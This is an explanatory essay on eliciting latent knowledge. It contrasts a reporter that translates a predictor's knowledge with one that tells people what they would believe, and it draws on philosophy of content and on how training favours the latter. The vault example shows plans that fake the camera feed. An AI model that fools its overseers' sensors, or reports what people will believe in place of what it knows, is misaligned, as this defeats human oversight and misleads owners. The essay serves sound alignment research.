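# Does a trained reporter say what a model knows or what a human would believe? Eliciting latent knowledge and theories of content

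## A predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. A system that has learned to predict some part of the world may have worked out facts that its predictions do not show. Developers would like to train it to report those facts when asked, but they can grade only the answers people can check. This training can equally well produce a system that answers with what a person would believe, whether or not it is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment.

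Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes a mental state about one thing and not another. A system that reports what is in a room and a system that reports what people would think is in the room seem to differ in what their answers are about, so a theory of aboutness might help. Such a theory could explain what a system's answers mean, predict which kind of system a training process will produce, or supply a test for telling the two kinds apart once somebody has built one. A theory that explains meaning well may still be no use for prediction or testing.

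### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a vast number of sensors and actuators (parts that move, lock and shut things), and its owner can watch the room through a camera. No person can work out how to operate all the actuators together to stop a clever thief, so the owner has an AI system do it.

The centre of that system is a predictor. It takes in the early part of a video from the camera and a possible plan of action for the actuators, and it outputs the later part of the video as it would look if the vault carried out the plan. People judge which predicted videos look good. Another model learns to imitate those judgements, and a search procedure then tries many plans and picks one whose predicted video scores well.

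Nothing in this loop checks the diamond itself. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or that feeds the camera a false picture, scores just as well as a plan that stops the thief. The search can find such a plan without any intent to deceive, because it selects plans that lead to videos people like. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are a sensible precaution but not a satisfying solution, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once. They would also rather avoid a world in which owners have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

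Their alternative starts from the idea that the predictor has, in some sense, already computed what happened. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Something in its computation must then reflect the interference with the camera, or the predictor would have forecast an empty pedestal. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which the predictor uses to make its predictions but which does not appear in them.

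"Knowledge" is a loose word here, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim to define it. They offer some signs that together make a strong case that a predictor knows a fact. One is that some feature of the predictor's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation is part of why the predictor does well. Another is that the system can predict how people use the relevant words, so a wrong answer cannot come from misunderstanding the question. They also restrict themselves to plain questions with plain answers, and call this the "narrow" version of the problem. It covers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, but not questions such as whether an object that a machine has assembled from scratch really counts as a strawberry.

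In their formal treatment of the problem, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact latent for the person asking if that person cannot observe it directly. The fact may or may not be latent for the machine. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The operator cannot read the laser points, but the drone's software can infer from them the size and shape of the objects ahead. The operator can therefore know less than the drone even though both have the same data. Likewise, the vault's owner may see every frame and every step of the plan and still not understand what the plan does.

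### What the reporter learns from

To get at the latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a second part to the system, called the reporter. They picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then generating a video from that. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state between these two steps, along with a question in ordinary language ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"), and outputs an answer.

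The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. The developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so that a person who watches the video and reads the plan can follow everything. The weak AI may even try to tamper with the camera now and then, as long as it does so clumsily enough for the person to notice. For each recorded episode a person poses a question that has a clear answer and supplies the right answer as a label. The reporter answers the same question from the predictor's state, and training adjusts the reporter so as to shrink the average error:

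L(R) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( R(qᵢ, zᵢ), hᵢ )

Here R is the reporter, N is the number of training cases, qᵢ is the question in case i, zᵢ is the predictor's internal state for that episode, and hᵢ is the human's label. The function ℓ measures how bad an answer is next to the label; it is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. (Christiano and colleagues write this as a few lines of pseudocode, in which the human scores the reporter's answer directly. The effect is the same.)

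The formula has no term for the diamond itself, only h, which is a person's judgement after watching a video and reading a plan. The developers hope this does not matter, since they have picked cases where the judgement is correct, and that a reporter which answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, and the natural way to answer a question might be to put that understanding into words. But they object that another kind of reporter fits the same labels.

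### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

To describe the rival exactly, "Eliciting latent knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons internally with a Bayes net, which is a graph of variables with probabilities attached. Each node stands for a variable, which can be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a particular wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first. Together these probabilities determine how likely each full combination of values is.

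To reason with such a net, one fixes the observed nodes and works out the probabilities of all the others. One can picture this as listing every possible world with its probability, crossing out the worlds that conflict with the observations, and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. The predictor fixes the early video and the plan, does this calculation, and reads off what the later video will probably look like. The human who labels the training data uses a different Bayes net. The human has seen the whole video, so he or she fixes the early video, the plan and the later video, infers the rest, and consults the nodes the question is about.

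Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network is not one tidy Bayes net. They assume one because they want a training method that works whatever the predictor's internal workings. A predictor could be a Bayes net, so a method that fails on one does not meet their goal. This is a fair way to find counterexamples, but it does not show that any actual network contains either of the two reporters.

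The predictor's net and the human's can represent the world very differently. The human's net may have a node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor's may instead have a separate node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

The direct translator is the reporter that the developers want. It starts from the probabilities that the predictor has computed for its own nodes. For each node in the human's net, it applies a function that takes some of the predictor's nodes as input and returns a value for the human's node. For the diamond's location, the function finds the points in space that contain a diamond and checks which of the human's options covers them. The direct translator then answers the question from the nodes that a human would consult.

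The human simulator reads only the early video, the plan and the predicted later video from the predictor. It then runs the human's own inference on them, fills in the human's nodes with what a person *would* believe given that evidence, and answers from those nodes. The direct translator instead fills in what the human *should* believe. The predictor's state may contain all the information about the tampering, but the human simulator doesn't use it.

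*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains the problem by contrasting these two reporters before presenting its own training method. Friedl and colleagues broaden the second reporter to an "evaluation simulator", since the grader need not be a person.

The example of diamonds and robbers leaves much vague, so Christiano and colleagues also work through a miniature world where both reporters can be defined exactly. This world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change from one step to the next by fixed rules. The predictor uses the rules to assign a probability to each possible history of the grid. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these numbers in terms of objects. One type of object, type D, has size five and moves diagonally. Each type is a particular pattern of cells,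 but the humans do not know that.

Now somebody asks how probable it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. Write P(c) for the probability that the predictor gives to a cell history c. The two answers are:

Direct translator: Σ P(c) · [1 if c has the D-pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0]

Human simulator: Σ P(c) · P_human(D at that place and time, given the counts that c would produce)

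Both sums run over the same histories with the same weights and differ in a single factor. For each history, the direct translator checks whether the pattern is there, and the human simulator calculates how confident a human who had seen the counts would be that it is there. Where the counts reveal the pattern, the two factors are nearly equal, and so are the answers.

### Four cases

The vault cases differ in whether the diamond is on the pedestal and whether it looks to a person as if it is. Here, "looks" refers to what a careful person would conclude from the whole video and the plan. If the video shows a thief holding a photograph of the diamond up to the lens, the viewer concludes that the diamond is gone, so it counts as looking absent even though the image still shows one. If the predictor has the facts right, the answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" are as follows.

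| The diamond is | It looks | Direct translator | Human simulator | Would a human label be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| absent | absent | No | No | Yes |
| absent | present | No | Yes | No |
| present | absent | Yes | No | No |

The developers need correct labels, so they train only on cases that people can judge. In these cases the diamond is either plainly there or plainly gone, so appearances match the facts. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore both give answers that match the labels. Every term in the sum is zero for both reporters, so L is zero for both and the training objective does not favor either one. More cases of the same sort would not change that. If training favors one reporter, the reason must lie elsewhere, such as in a tendency of the training process to find simpler functions first.

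The two reporters give different answers when a fake looks real. The direct translator answers "No" and the owner rejects the plan. The human simulator answers "Yes", so the search can still prefer plans that deceive the owner, as it could before anyone added a reporter. The reporters disagree just as clearly in the reverse case, such as when a fault makes the camera show an empty pedestal while the diamond is safe, but the only harm to the owner is a false alarm. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the dangerous case as a pair of worlds with the same predicted picture and different realities. The human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds because it relies only on the picture, while the direct translator gives a different answer for each.

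A person can also be partly fooled, which the table doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which has a 1% chance of happening. The plan also involves repeatedly reading one location in memory. A person notices this but sees no significance in it, and puts the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor has inferred that the repeated reading helps to corrupt the camera, and puts the chance at 49%. By the predictor's figures, the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who saw it look safe would consider a real defence and a tampered camera equally likely, having given each a 1% chance beforehand. The human simulator therefore gives roughly a 25% chance that the diamond is safe and a 25% chance of tampering, while the direct translator gives 1% and 49%. An owner who relied on the human simulator would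 not be completely reassured, but would still overestimate the chance that the diamond is safe by a factor of 25.

The direct translator passes on what the predictor's state implies, and predictors make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable by the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed. A direct translator attached to a mistaken predictor therefore gives honest answers that are false. The goal of ELK is honesty, which a system can achieve without knowing everything.

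### What an answer is about

The direct translator depends on functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's. Christiano and colleagues concede in a note that they cannot specify in general what these functions should do, or even say why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to something real, so translation would go from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human's net. *Prizes for ELK proposals* likewise describes two models of one underlying world and a map between them that nobody yet knows how to find. In *ARC's first technical report*, the short note announcing the work, the Alignment Research Center also described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

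Friedl and colleagues prove their theorems by assuming that this difficulty does not arise. In their formal model, the system and its developers share one set of variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something that matches nothing in the system's model. Theories of content try to explain which part of reality a given internal state corresponds to.

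Content is what someone thinks, says or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a thought whose content is that blossoms are forming. A theory of content should explain why the thought has that content, rather than being about the sun shining or about nothing at all. Here, calling a state "about" blossoms means that blossoms determine whether it is true or false. If there are no blossoms on the tree, the thought is false, whether or not the sun is shining. Unlike standing next to something, thinking about it doesn't require it to exist, so a child can think about a unicorn.

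A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge at a weather station jams and then always shows "no wind". In a gale this reading is wrong, but only because it is about the wind. If it were about the position of the gauge's moving parts, it would be accurate, since they are standing still. Any account of what a state is about therefore has to allow for the state being wrong, which is hard to do.

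The gauge also shows that a state has near causes and far ones, which philosophers call proximal and distal. Garson gives the usual illustration in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Someone sees a snake, which throws a snake-shaped pattern onto the retina at the back of the eye, and the pattern brings about a state in the brain. The question is why that state is about the snake rather than the pattern, since both cause it and they ordinarily occur together. When the thing in the grass is a rubber toy, the answer determines whether the person has made a mistake. They have if the state is about a snake, but not if it is about the pattern on the retina, because the pattern is there.

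The vault case has the same structure, with the video corresponding to the retina, the diamond to the snake, and the thief's fake to the rubber toy. When a fake is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "Yes." That answer is false if it is about the diamond, but true if it is about what a person would believe.

The question was in English, where "diamond" means diamond, so the answer is false because the diamond has gone. That is surely the right reading for the owner, but it takes the meaning from the people who use the words, so it fits both reporters equally. When the real diamond is in plain view, both reporters output "Yes", and in English both answers are about the diamond and true. We therefore can't tell from the answer's meaning which reporter produced it. If content distinguishes the two reporters, it must be the content of the states inside the machine that lead to the answer.

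A direct translator needs the predictor to have states that are about the diamond. But the predictor's training penalises only errors about the video, and people disagree about whether a system trained this way has states about diamonds at all, or only about pictures of them.

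## Is this the same as asking whether a model represents text or the world?

Most of the writing on this disagreement concerns language models. A language model learns by predicting words, much as the vault's predictor learns by predicting video. The people who wrote those words were mostly writing about other things, such as planets or apples. The text-or-world question is whether the internal states of a model that predicts well are about planets and apples or only about the words. If this were the same as the question about reporters, any progress on it for language models would carry over to the vault.

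### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text is not enough to learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call any observable realisation of language "form", such as ink on paper, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that somebody can use e to evoke, such as getting a window opened. Understanding e means recovering i. To do this, speakers rely on a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning s in a language such as English. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form has too little information to learn either relation.

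In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it has noticed that B tended to respond to similar messages with praise, so it praises the catapult. A is satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

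The story supports a claim about behaviour, that the octopus will eventually give itself away, and a claim about content, that it hasn't learned what the words stand for even while its replies pass as a person's. The behavioural claim has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had argued that no amount of extra text would help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But memorising may not be the only alternative to understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most language models can store only a small part of their training text, so they need some other way to guess the missing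 word. He thinks they guess well by modelling how the things in the text relate to one another.

The claim about content holds up better. Bender and Koller isolate it with two tests. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and say that this is the point, because the training data leave out what the model would need. They allow one exception. The code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, so a learner equipped by its developers to interpret them could learn something about what the code does. This concession may be larger than it looks, because a unit test is only more text, and ordinary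 writing also contains many measurements, eyewitness descriptions and reports of whether a forecast came true.

### Where the words came from

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the training text was never just form. Suppose some ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke is talking about Peano even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Whom he refers to depends not on his beliefs but on the history of the name, which goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism about reference, and it owes most to Saul Kripke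 and Hilary Putnam.

The words in a language model's training data have the same sort of history. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't settle whether models count as members, though they find the usual reasons for doubt unconvincing. They also note that their question differs slightly from that of Bender and Koller, who ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words stand in that relation.

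This change matters for ELK because a reporter reads the predictor's internal states, and a word's history tells us little about them. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist argument but objects that a bare chain of uses doesn't explain what inside the model lets inherited reference guide its behaviour. On Rhee's account, people's dealings with the world shape language and, through it, the training data. Training then turns recurring relations in the data into numerical relations among the model's states. These relations let the model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, but any reference it achieves this way is second-hand, because it depends on people's dealings with the world.

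Søgaard sorts the positions people have taken by distinguishing inferential from referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, for example that buying a car is buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how text relates to things. Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that language models have either kind, and some grant them only inferential semantics. Others grant them reference as well, and base it on the structure of the model's states, on the history of its words, or on conversation with people during training. (Some also appeal to what training selects a model's states to do.) Søgaard thinks language models have both kinds, and that reference depends partly on internal structure and partly on external history.

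Søgaard's evidence for internal structure comes from matching experiments. Researchers have aligned the vectors for words in two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Others have matched a language model's vectors to those of a vision model. Søgaard argues that these matches would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. But he claims only "weak reference", which is reference to some *representation* of the world, such as the vision model's vectors. This is the difficulty for the owner of the vault, because a state that lines up with pictures of diamonds can't reassure someone who suspects the pictures.

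Søgaard also rejects the view that human feedback in training makes chatbots the only language models whose words refer. If a model was already so good at conversation that the feedback changed nothing in it, its words would refer after the feedback but not before, even though its weights were the same. He finds this absurd. A determined externalist could accept it, since Luke and the ants also produce the same marks and only Luke's refer.

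In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent text rather than the world. He treats a language model as something like a map or a scientific model, and asks what makes such a thing a model *of* its target. The answer could be resemblance, the user's intention, or a norm about how people ought to use it, and Ruyant prefers the norm. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, and their intentions do not make it a map of Brussels.

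Ruyant then considers a model that receives "Venus is a" and outputs "planet". He says that the output stands for an English word rather than a kind of astronomical body, for three reasons. Language models train on text, their makers call them models of language, and they work with fragments such as "und", "es" and "ired", which are parts of words and not of things. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, where the makers decide what is appropriate when they clean the data and tune the model. On his view, a user who chats with a language model is taking part in a fiction.

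The argument from fragments is weak, since the letters in an astronomy textbook are not parts of planets either, yet the book represents planets. The argument from training data also needs more support. Ruyant allows that a system trained on molecular data represents molecules, but such data are instrument readings, and he would have to explain why training on readings yields a representation of molecules while training on sentences yields only a representation of text. His conclusion also concerns what language models are for. He grants that language reflects some aspects of the world and that people can use it to draw conclusions about the world, so a system meant to represent text could still have latent knowledge.

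### The cable and the camera

The vault and octopus examples are closely parallel. Video corresponds to text, and the diamond to the coconut. In both, the training signal is proximal and the thing people care about is distal. They also fail in similar ways. The octopus does fine until something depends on coconuts themselves and not just on talk about them, and the human simulator does fine until the video no longer shows whether the diamond is there. These similarities are a good reason to treat the two questions as one.

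The two questions are different. The text-or-world question is about what a predictor's existing states represent. The eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) question is which function a second system, the reporter, will learn when it trains on those states. Someone could know what every state in the predictor represents and still not know which of them the reporter will use.

| The predictor's states are about | Can training produce a direct translator? | Can training produce a human simulator? |
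|---|---|---|
| observations only | No, the predictor has no view of the diamond to translate | Yes, the reporter needs only the video, the plan and a model of human inference |
| the world behind the observations | Yes | Yes, if the reporter ignores the states about the diamond |

The right-hand column has the same answer in both rows, so showing that a predictor represents the world does not rule out a human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes the second row, and the problem still arises. A direct translator does, however, require a predictor that represents the world.

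The claim that a predictor must represent the world to have latent knowledge needs a qualification, because its states might be "only about observations" in two senses. In the first, nothing in the states distinguishes a safe diamond from a convincing fake, so the predictor has no latent knowledge of the theft for a reporter to extract. In the second, the predictor has a state that reliably accompanies tampering, but a strict theory of content counts that state as being about a pattern in future frames. An owner could still use the state to detect tampering, much as a doctor can use a column of mercury to detect a fever without deciding whether the mercury is about fevers. Christiano and colleagues would probably call the state knowledge, since their signs of knowledge include a robust correlation that helps the predictor do well. ELK would therefore remain a problem even if philosophers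 concluded that the state is about video.

Much depends here on what "robust" means, though. In every easy case, a state that tracks the diamond's appearance also tracks the diamond. An owner needs to know which of the two the state will track when they no longer occur together, and describing the state's content might be a way to specify that.

The second row raises a different problem, because a predictor's states might be about the world in terms that no person recognises. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a renderer that turns it into video of ourselves walking around. The code would be about our world if anything is, but it might contain nothing labelled "diamond", and we would have to work out which patterns in it are the diamonds. They call this task ontology identification, and it is hard even when nobody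 doubts that the model describes reality.

Video also differs from text in how it connects to the world. Bender and Koller count photographs among the data that could ground a model's words, so by their standard the vault's predictor is already connected to the world. Words connect to coconuts by a convention that an octopus on a cable has no access to. The connection between video and diamonds runs through light and lenses, and a predictor can learn a lot about how those work. The owner worries that someone may interfere with this connection.

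### What people believe

With language, a model's state could also be about a third thing, the writer's beliefs. In the vault, light travels from the diamond to the camera, and human beliefs play no part until a person labels the reporter's training cases. Text depends on beliefs from the start, because someone who writes that the shop is shut does so because she thinks it is shut. A model that predicts text must therefore predict what people believe, at least when their beliefs affect what they write.

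The saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice is false, since tall towers are struck many times. A good language model has to predict both the saying in a character's dialogue and the correction in a meteorology textbook. To do this, it has to track who is writing and what that sort of person thinks. It also needs a representation from which the textbook's sentence follows, which could be of lightning itself or of what meteorologists believe about lightning. The model's prediction score rarely separates the two, because nearly every sentence about lightning depends on somebody's beliefs. Instrument logs are an exception, because the times and places recorded automatically at a mast depend on where the lightning went, whatever anyone thinks about it.

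Suppose developers attach a reporter and ask whether lightning can strike the same place twice. A grader who believes the saying that it can't gives "No" as the label. In the vault example, the developers avoid wrong labels by choosing cases that people can judge. That is harder with a misconception, because the grader feels sure of the wrong answer. As Christiano and colleagues note, any such mistake favours the human simulator, which copies it.

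Even if all the labels are right, the human simulator is easier to learn here than in the vault case. In the vault case, a reporter that simulates people has to carry out the human's inference itself. A language model that predicts what ordinary people say may already have a state for what they think about lightning, so the reporter can read it off. Fine-tuning also brings in human judgement. As Ruyant describes, developers often train a separate model to predict how a person would rate a piece of text, then train the language model to score well by those predictions.

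*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the result with a comic example in which a language model answers each question by calculating what the human is most likely to believe. One of its answers is that it is now completely honest. When the questioner asks for a superintelligent insight, the answer is that his outgroup causes all problems, and he is delighted. Removing every mistake from the training answers would not prevent this, for the same reason as in the vault example.

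In a language model, then, each reporter may accurately read out a different one of the predictor's states. One reads the state for lightning, and the other, the human simulator, reads the state for what people think about lightning. The human simulator would then be translating accurately, but from the wrong state. This brings the text-or-world question closer to ELK than the vault example does, because telling the reporters apart now requires saying what two internal states are about. Which state training will attach the reporter to is a separate question.

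### Three targets for a report

A report's target could be what the human believes, what the predictor believes, or the fact. When the answer is yes or no, at least two of the three must agree.

| Question | Human's belief | Predictor's belief | Fact | Out of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does lightning cause thunder? | Yes | Yes | Yes | none |
| Can lightning strike the same place twice? | No | Yes | Yes | the human |
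| Did lightning hit the grader's oak tree last night? | Yes | No | Yes | the predictor |
| Do continents move? (asked in 1850, of a model trained on the books of that time) | No | No | Yes | the fact |

The human simulator gives the answers in the human's belief column, and the direct translator gives those in the predictor's belief column. ELK exists for questions like the one about striking twice, where the predictor knows better than the person asking.

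In the oak tree example, the grader saw the strike but the predictor has no record of it, so the label is correct and training penalizes the direct translator for reporting what the predictor represents. A developer who wants a direct translator therefore has to leave out questions on which the human knows more than the predictor, as well as questions on which the human is wrong. In the continents example, both reporters give the same false answer, and no method of reading the predictor can do better.

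The owner wants the fact, but nobody can train for it directly outside the cases people can check, so the predictor's belief is the best available substitute. That belief is also the least clearly defined of the three. A language model assigns some probability to both the saying and the correction, depending on the surrounding text, and it is not obvious that either counts as the model's own belief. On Ruyant's view, asking what such a system believes would be misplaced.

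### From one point of view to a shared one

Direct translation is supposed to express the predictor's belief in human terms, which raises the question of what would make the translation correct. We can think of a predictor as having a first-person perspective. It learns by predicting its own observations, and the only meaning its training gives to "true" is that the next observation matches the prediction.

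Imagine two predictors in the vault, each with a camera on an opposite wall. One expects a bright patch at the top left of its picture, and the other expects one at the lower right. Neither predictor can use the other's forecast, so copying it across would not translate it, and nothing in their scores links the two patches to the same diamond. People get around this with a third-person perspective, a common description such as "on the pedestal by the north wall", which each party can convert into its own expectations. Once both views are in the common description, they agree if they are the same. The reporter's task is then to translate the predictor's first-person view into the third-person view that people share.

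One can make this more exact by treating the shared perspective as a probability distribution that covers ordinary events and also the workings of the machine. Let X be the event that the diamond is on the pedestal, and let t be a complete record of what the predictor computed. The correct translation and the human simulator's answer are then:

Translation: P_shared( X given t )

Human simulator: P_human( X given the video and the plan )

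Both give probabilities for an event that people understand, but only the translation uses any trace that tampering leaves in the machine's internal state.

The drawback is that P_shared must already contain the connection between the machine's states and diamonds. It must also cover ways the world might be that people haven't thought of, in case the predictor has found one. Anyone who had this distribution would have solved ontology identification. If we replace it with the best judgement people could reach after long study, the proposal amounts to having people examine the machine and work out what it knows.

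What a state is evidence for can also differ from what it is about. A weather gauge with crossed wires, which always shows calm in a gale and a gale in calm weather, is excellent evidence about the wind for anyone who knows of the fault, but its readings are still wrong. The formula gives the owner the useful probability, but it does not capture what the gauge or the predictor misrepresented.

### Three jobs for a theory

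The three jobs that a theory of content might do for ELK, which are explaining meaning, predicting and testing, make different demands on it.

A theory of what a reporter's answers and the states behind them mean has to specify when each would be true. If the theory counts the human simulator's "Yes" as true because that answer correctly states what a person would believe, its defender has to explain to the owner why the answer is about a person's belief when the question was about a diamond.

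Developers want to know which reporter will come out of training before they rely on it, so a theory that predicts this can use only the predictor, the labels and the training method. A theory that assigns content to a finished system, based on what the system does or how it came about, can't make this prediction unless someone adds a reason why training would favour one outcome.

The developers need a test they can run in hard cases, where they don't know whether the diamond is there. Learning that a direct translator's answers depend on the real diamond doesn't help if they can only check this by looking for the diamond themselves.

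Externalism about reference gives a good account of what a reporter's words mean. If the reporter belongs to the community of English speakers, its "diamond" refers to diamonds, and a human simulator that answers "Yes" about a fake has said something false. But externalism can't predict which reporter training will produce, because every candidate inherits the same words with the same history. It also provides no test for telling the candidates apart, as one of Søgaard's objections to pure externalism illustrates. Two models train on identical data, which include only one sentence about slamming a door, "Benny slams the door". Both learn to complete it correctly, one by relying on the word "slams" and the other on "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, but an externalist has no grounds for saying this, because the words have the same history in both models. To tell the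 models apart, one would have to look inside them to see which word each relies on, or test them on a sentence in which Benny does something else. The equivalent test for a reporter is a fake diamond that looks real, and the developers have no label for that case.

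## Which reporter training favours

We can answer much of this question by treating it as a question about learning, without a theory of what the model's states mean. Training searches for a function that fits the labels. Which function it finds depends on how closely each candidate fits and, when several fit equally well, on which is easiest for the training procedure to reach.

### A hundred wrong labels

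Suppose the developers collect 10,000 labelled cases, and that in 100 of them a convincing fake fooled the person who wrote the label. The label in those cases is "Yes", although the diamond has gone and the predictor has worked this out. The human simulator calculates what a person would believe, so it also answers "Yes" and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator answers "No" and matches 9,900. If the penalty ℓ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the average errors are:

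Human simulator: L = 0 / 10,000 = 0

Direct translator: L = 100 / 10,000 = 0.01

Training that minimizes L favours the human simulator. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't change this, because even with a million of them, L would still be 0.01 higher for the direct translator than for the human simulator.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If 60 of the 100 errors were slips of the finger, the human simulator could not predict them and would match 9,940 labels. It would still score higher because of the other 40 errors, where the evidence misled people predictably.

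Some people see this as the central problem. Christiano and colleagues cite the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is tentatively optimistic about present-day systems but expects that the best possible predictor of the labels will always include a model of the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues think developers have several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so that quirks of wording don't count as mistakes. A second AI system could point out how a label might be wrong, and the labeller could then leave out any case that had become doubtful. Developers could also look for the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and check those by hand.

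The error rate would have to be very low. If 10,000 labels are enough to train a direct translator, Christiano and colleagues would accept a rate well below one in 10,000, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. For a billion labels, they want about one error in a billion, which they think might be possible with enough care. Such accuracy is more plausible for labels about a diamond in plain view than for labels about a popular misconception like the one about lightning.

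### Builder and breaker

With no errors, L is zero for both reporters. The developers can then look for labels on which the two reporters differ, or make training reward something besides accuracy. Christiano and colleagues explore both options through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the human might work, and a bad reporter that the strategy would produce in that case. The builder may object that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would not find the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another strategy, even if the scenario is far-fetched.

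They chose this strict rule because they fear a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. The rule is also quick to apply, since they can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

The builder's first idea for better labels is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who happens to consider only a few others sees nothing wrong. The operator writes the label, so a reporter that imitates the observer makes mistakes in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fits the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that relies on facts about transistors that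 no person knows.

Next, the builder gives people AI assistants that do research and explain the results, so that the labellers come to understand transistors too. The breaker answers that training a model to explain something may cost far more than training it to predict the same thing. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers with a limited budget would then have a predictor that knows things their best-informed labellers don't. In this case, the bad reporter imitates the best-informed labellers the developers could afford.

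Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best and use it to label the cases. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who used such a model would predict the video very well but be unable to say where the diamond was. They would have to match the model's concepts to their own, a task called ontology identification.

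The usual example is a predictor that reasons about atoms where people reason about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the mismatch would be this simple, and worried most about models whose inner workings match no concept a person would recognize. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty, because a predictor might also run its own learning or planning processes, which could hold further latent knowledge.

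None of these changes to the labels removes the last bad reporter, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* states the suspicion that better data alone will not be enough. Most of the remaining proposals are regularizers. A regularizer is an extra term in training that rewards or penalizes some property of the reporter besides its accuracy, so that training minimizes

L(R) + λ · C(R)

where C(R) is the size of the penalty on reporter R and λ sets how heavily it counts. When both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the one with the smaller C wins. The formula also gives the number of label errors that a preference for translation can absorb. In the example with a hundred wrong labels, the direct translator wins if its penalty is smaller than the human simulator's by enough that λ times the difference exceeds 0.01.

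### Two description lengths

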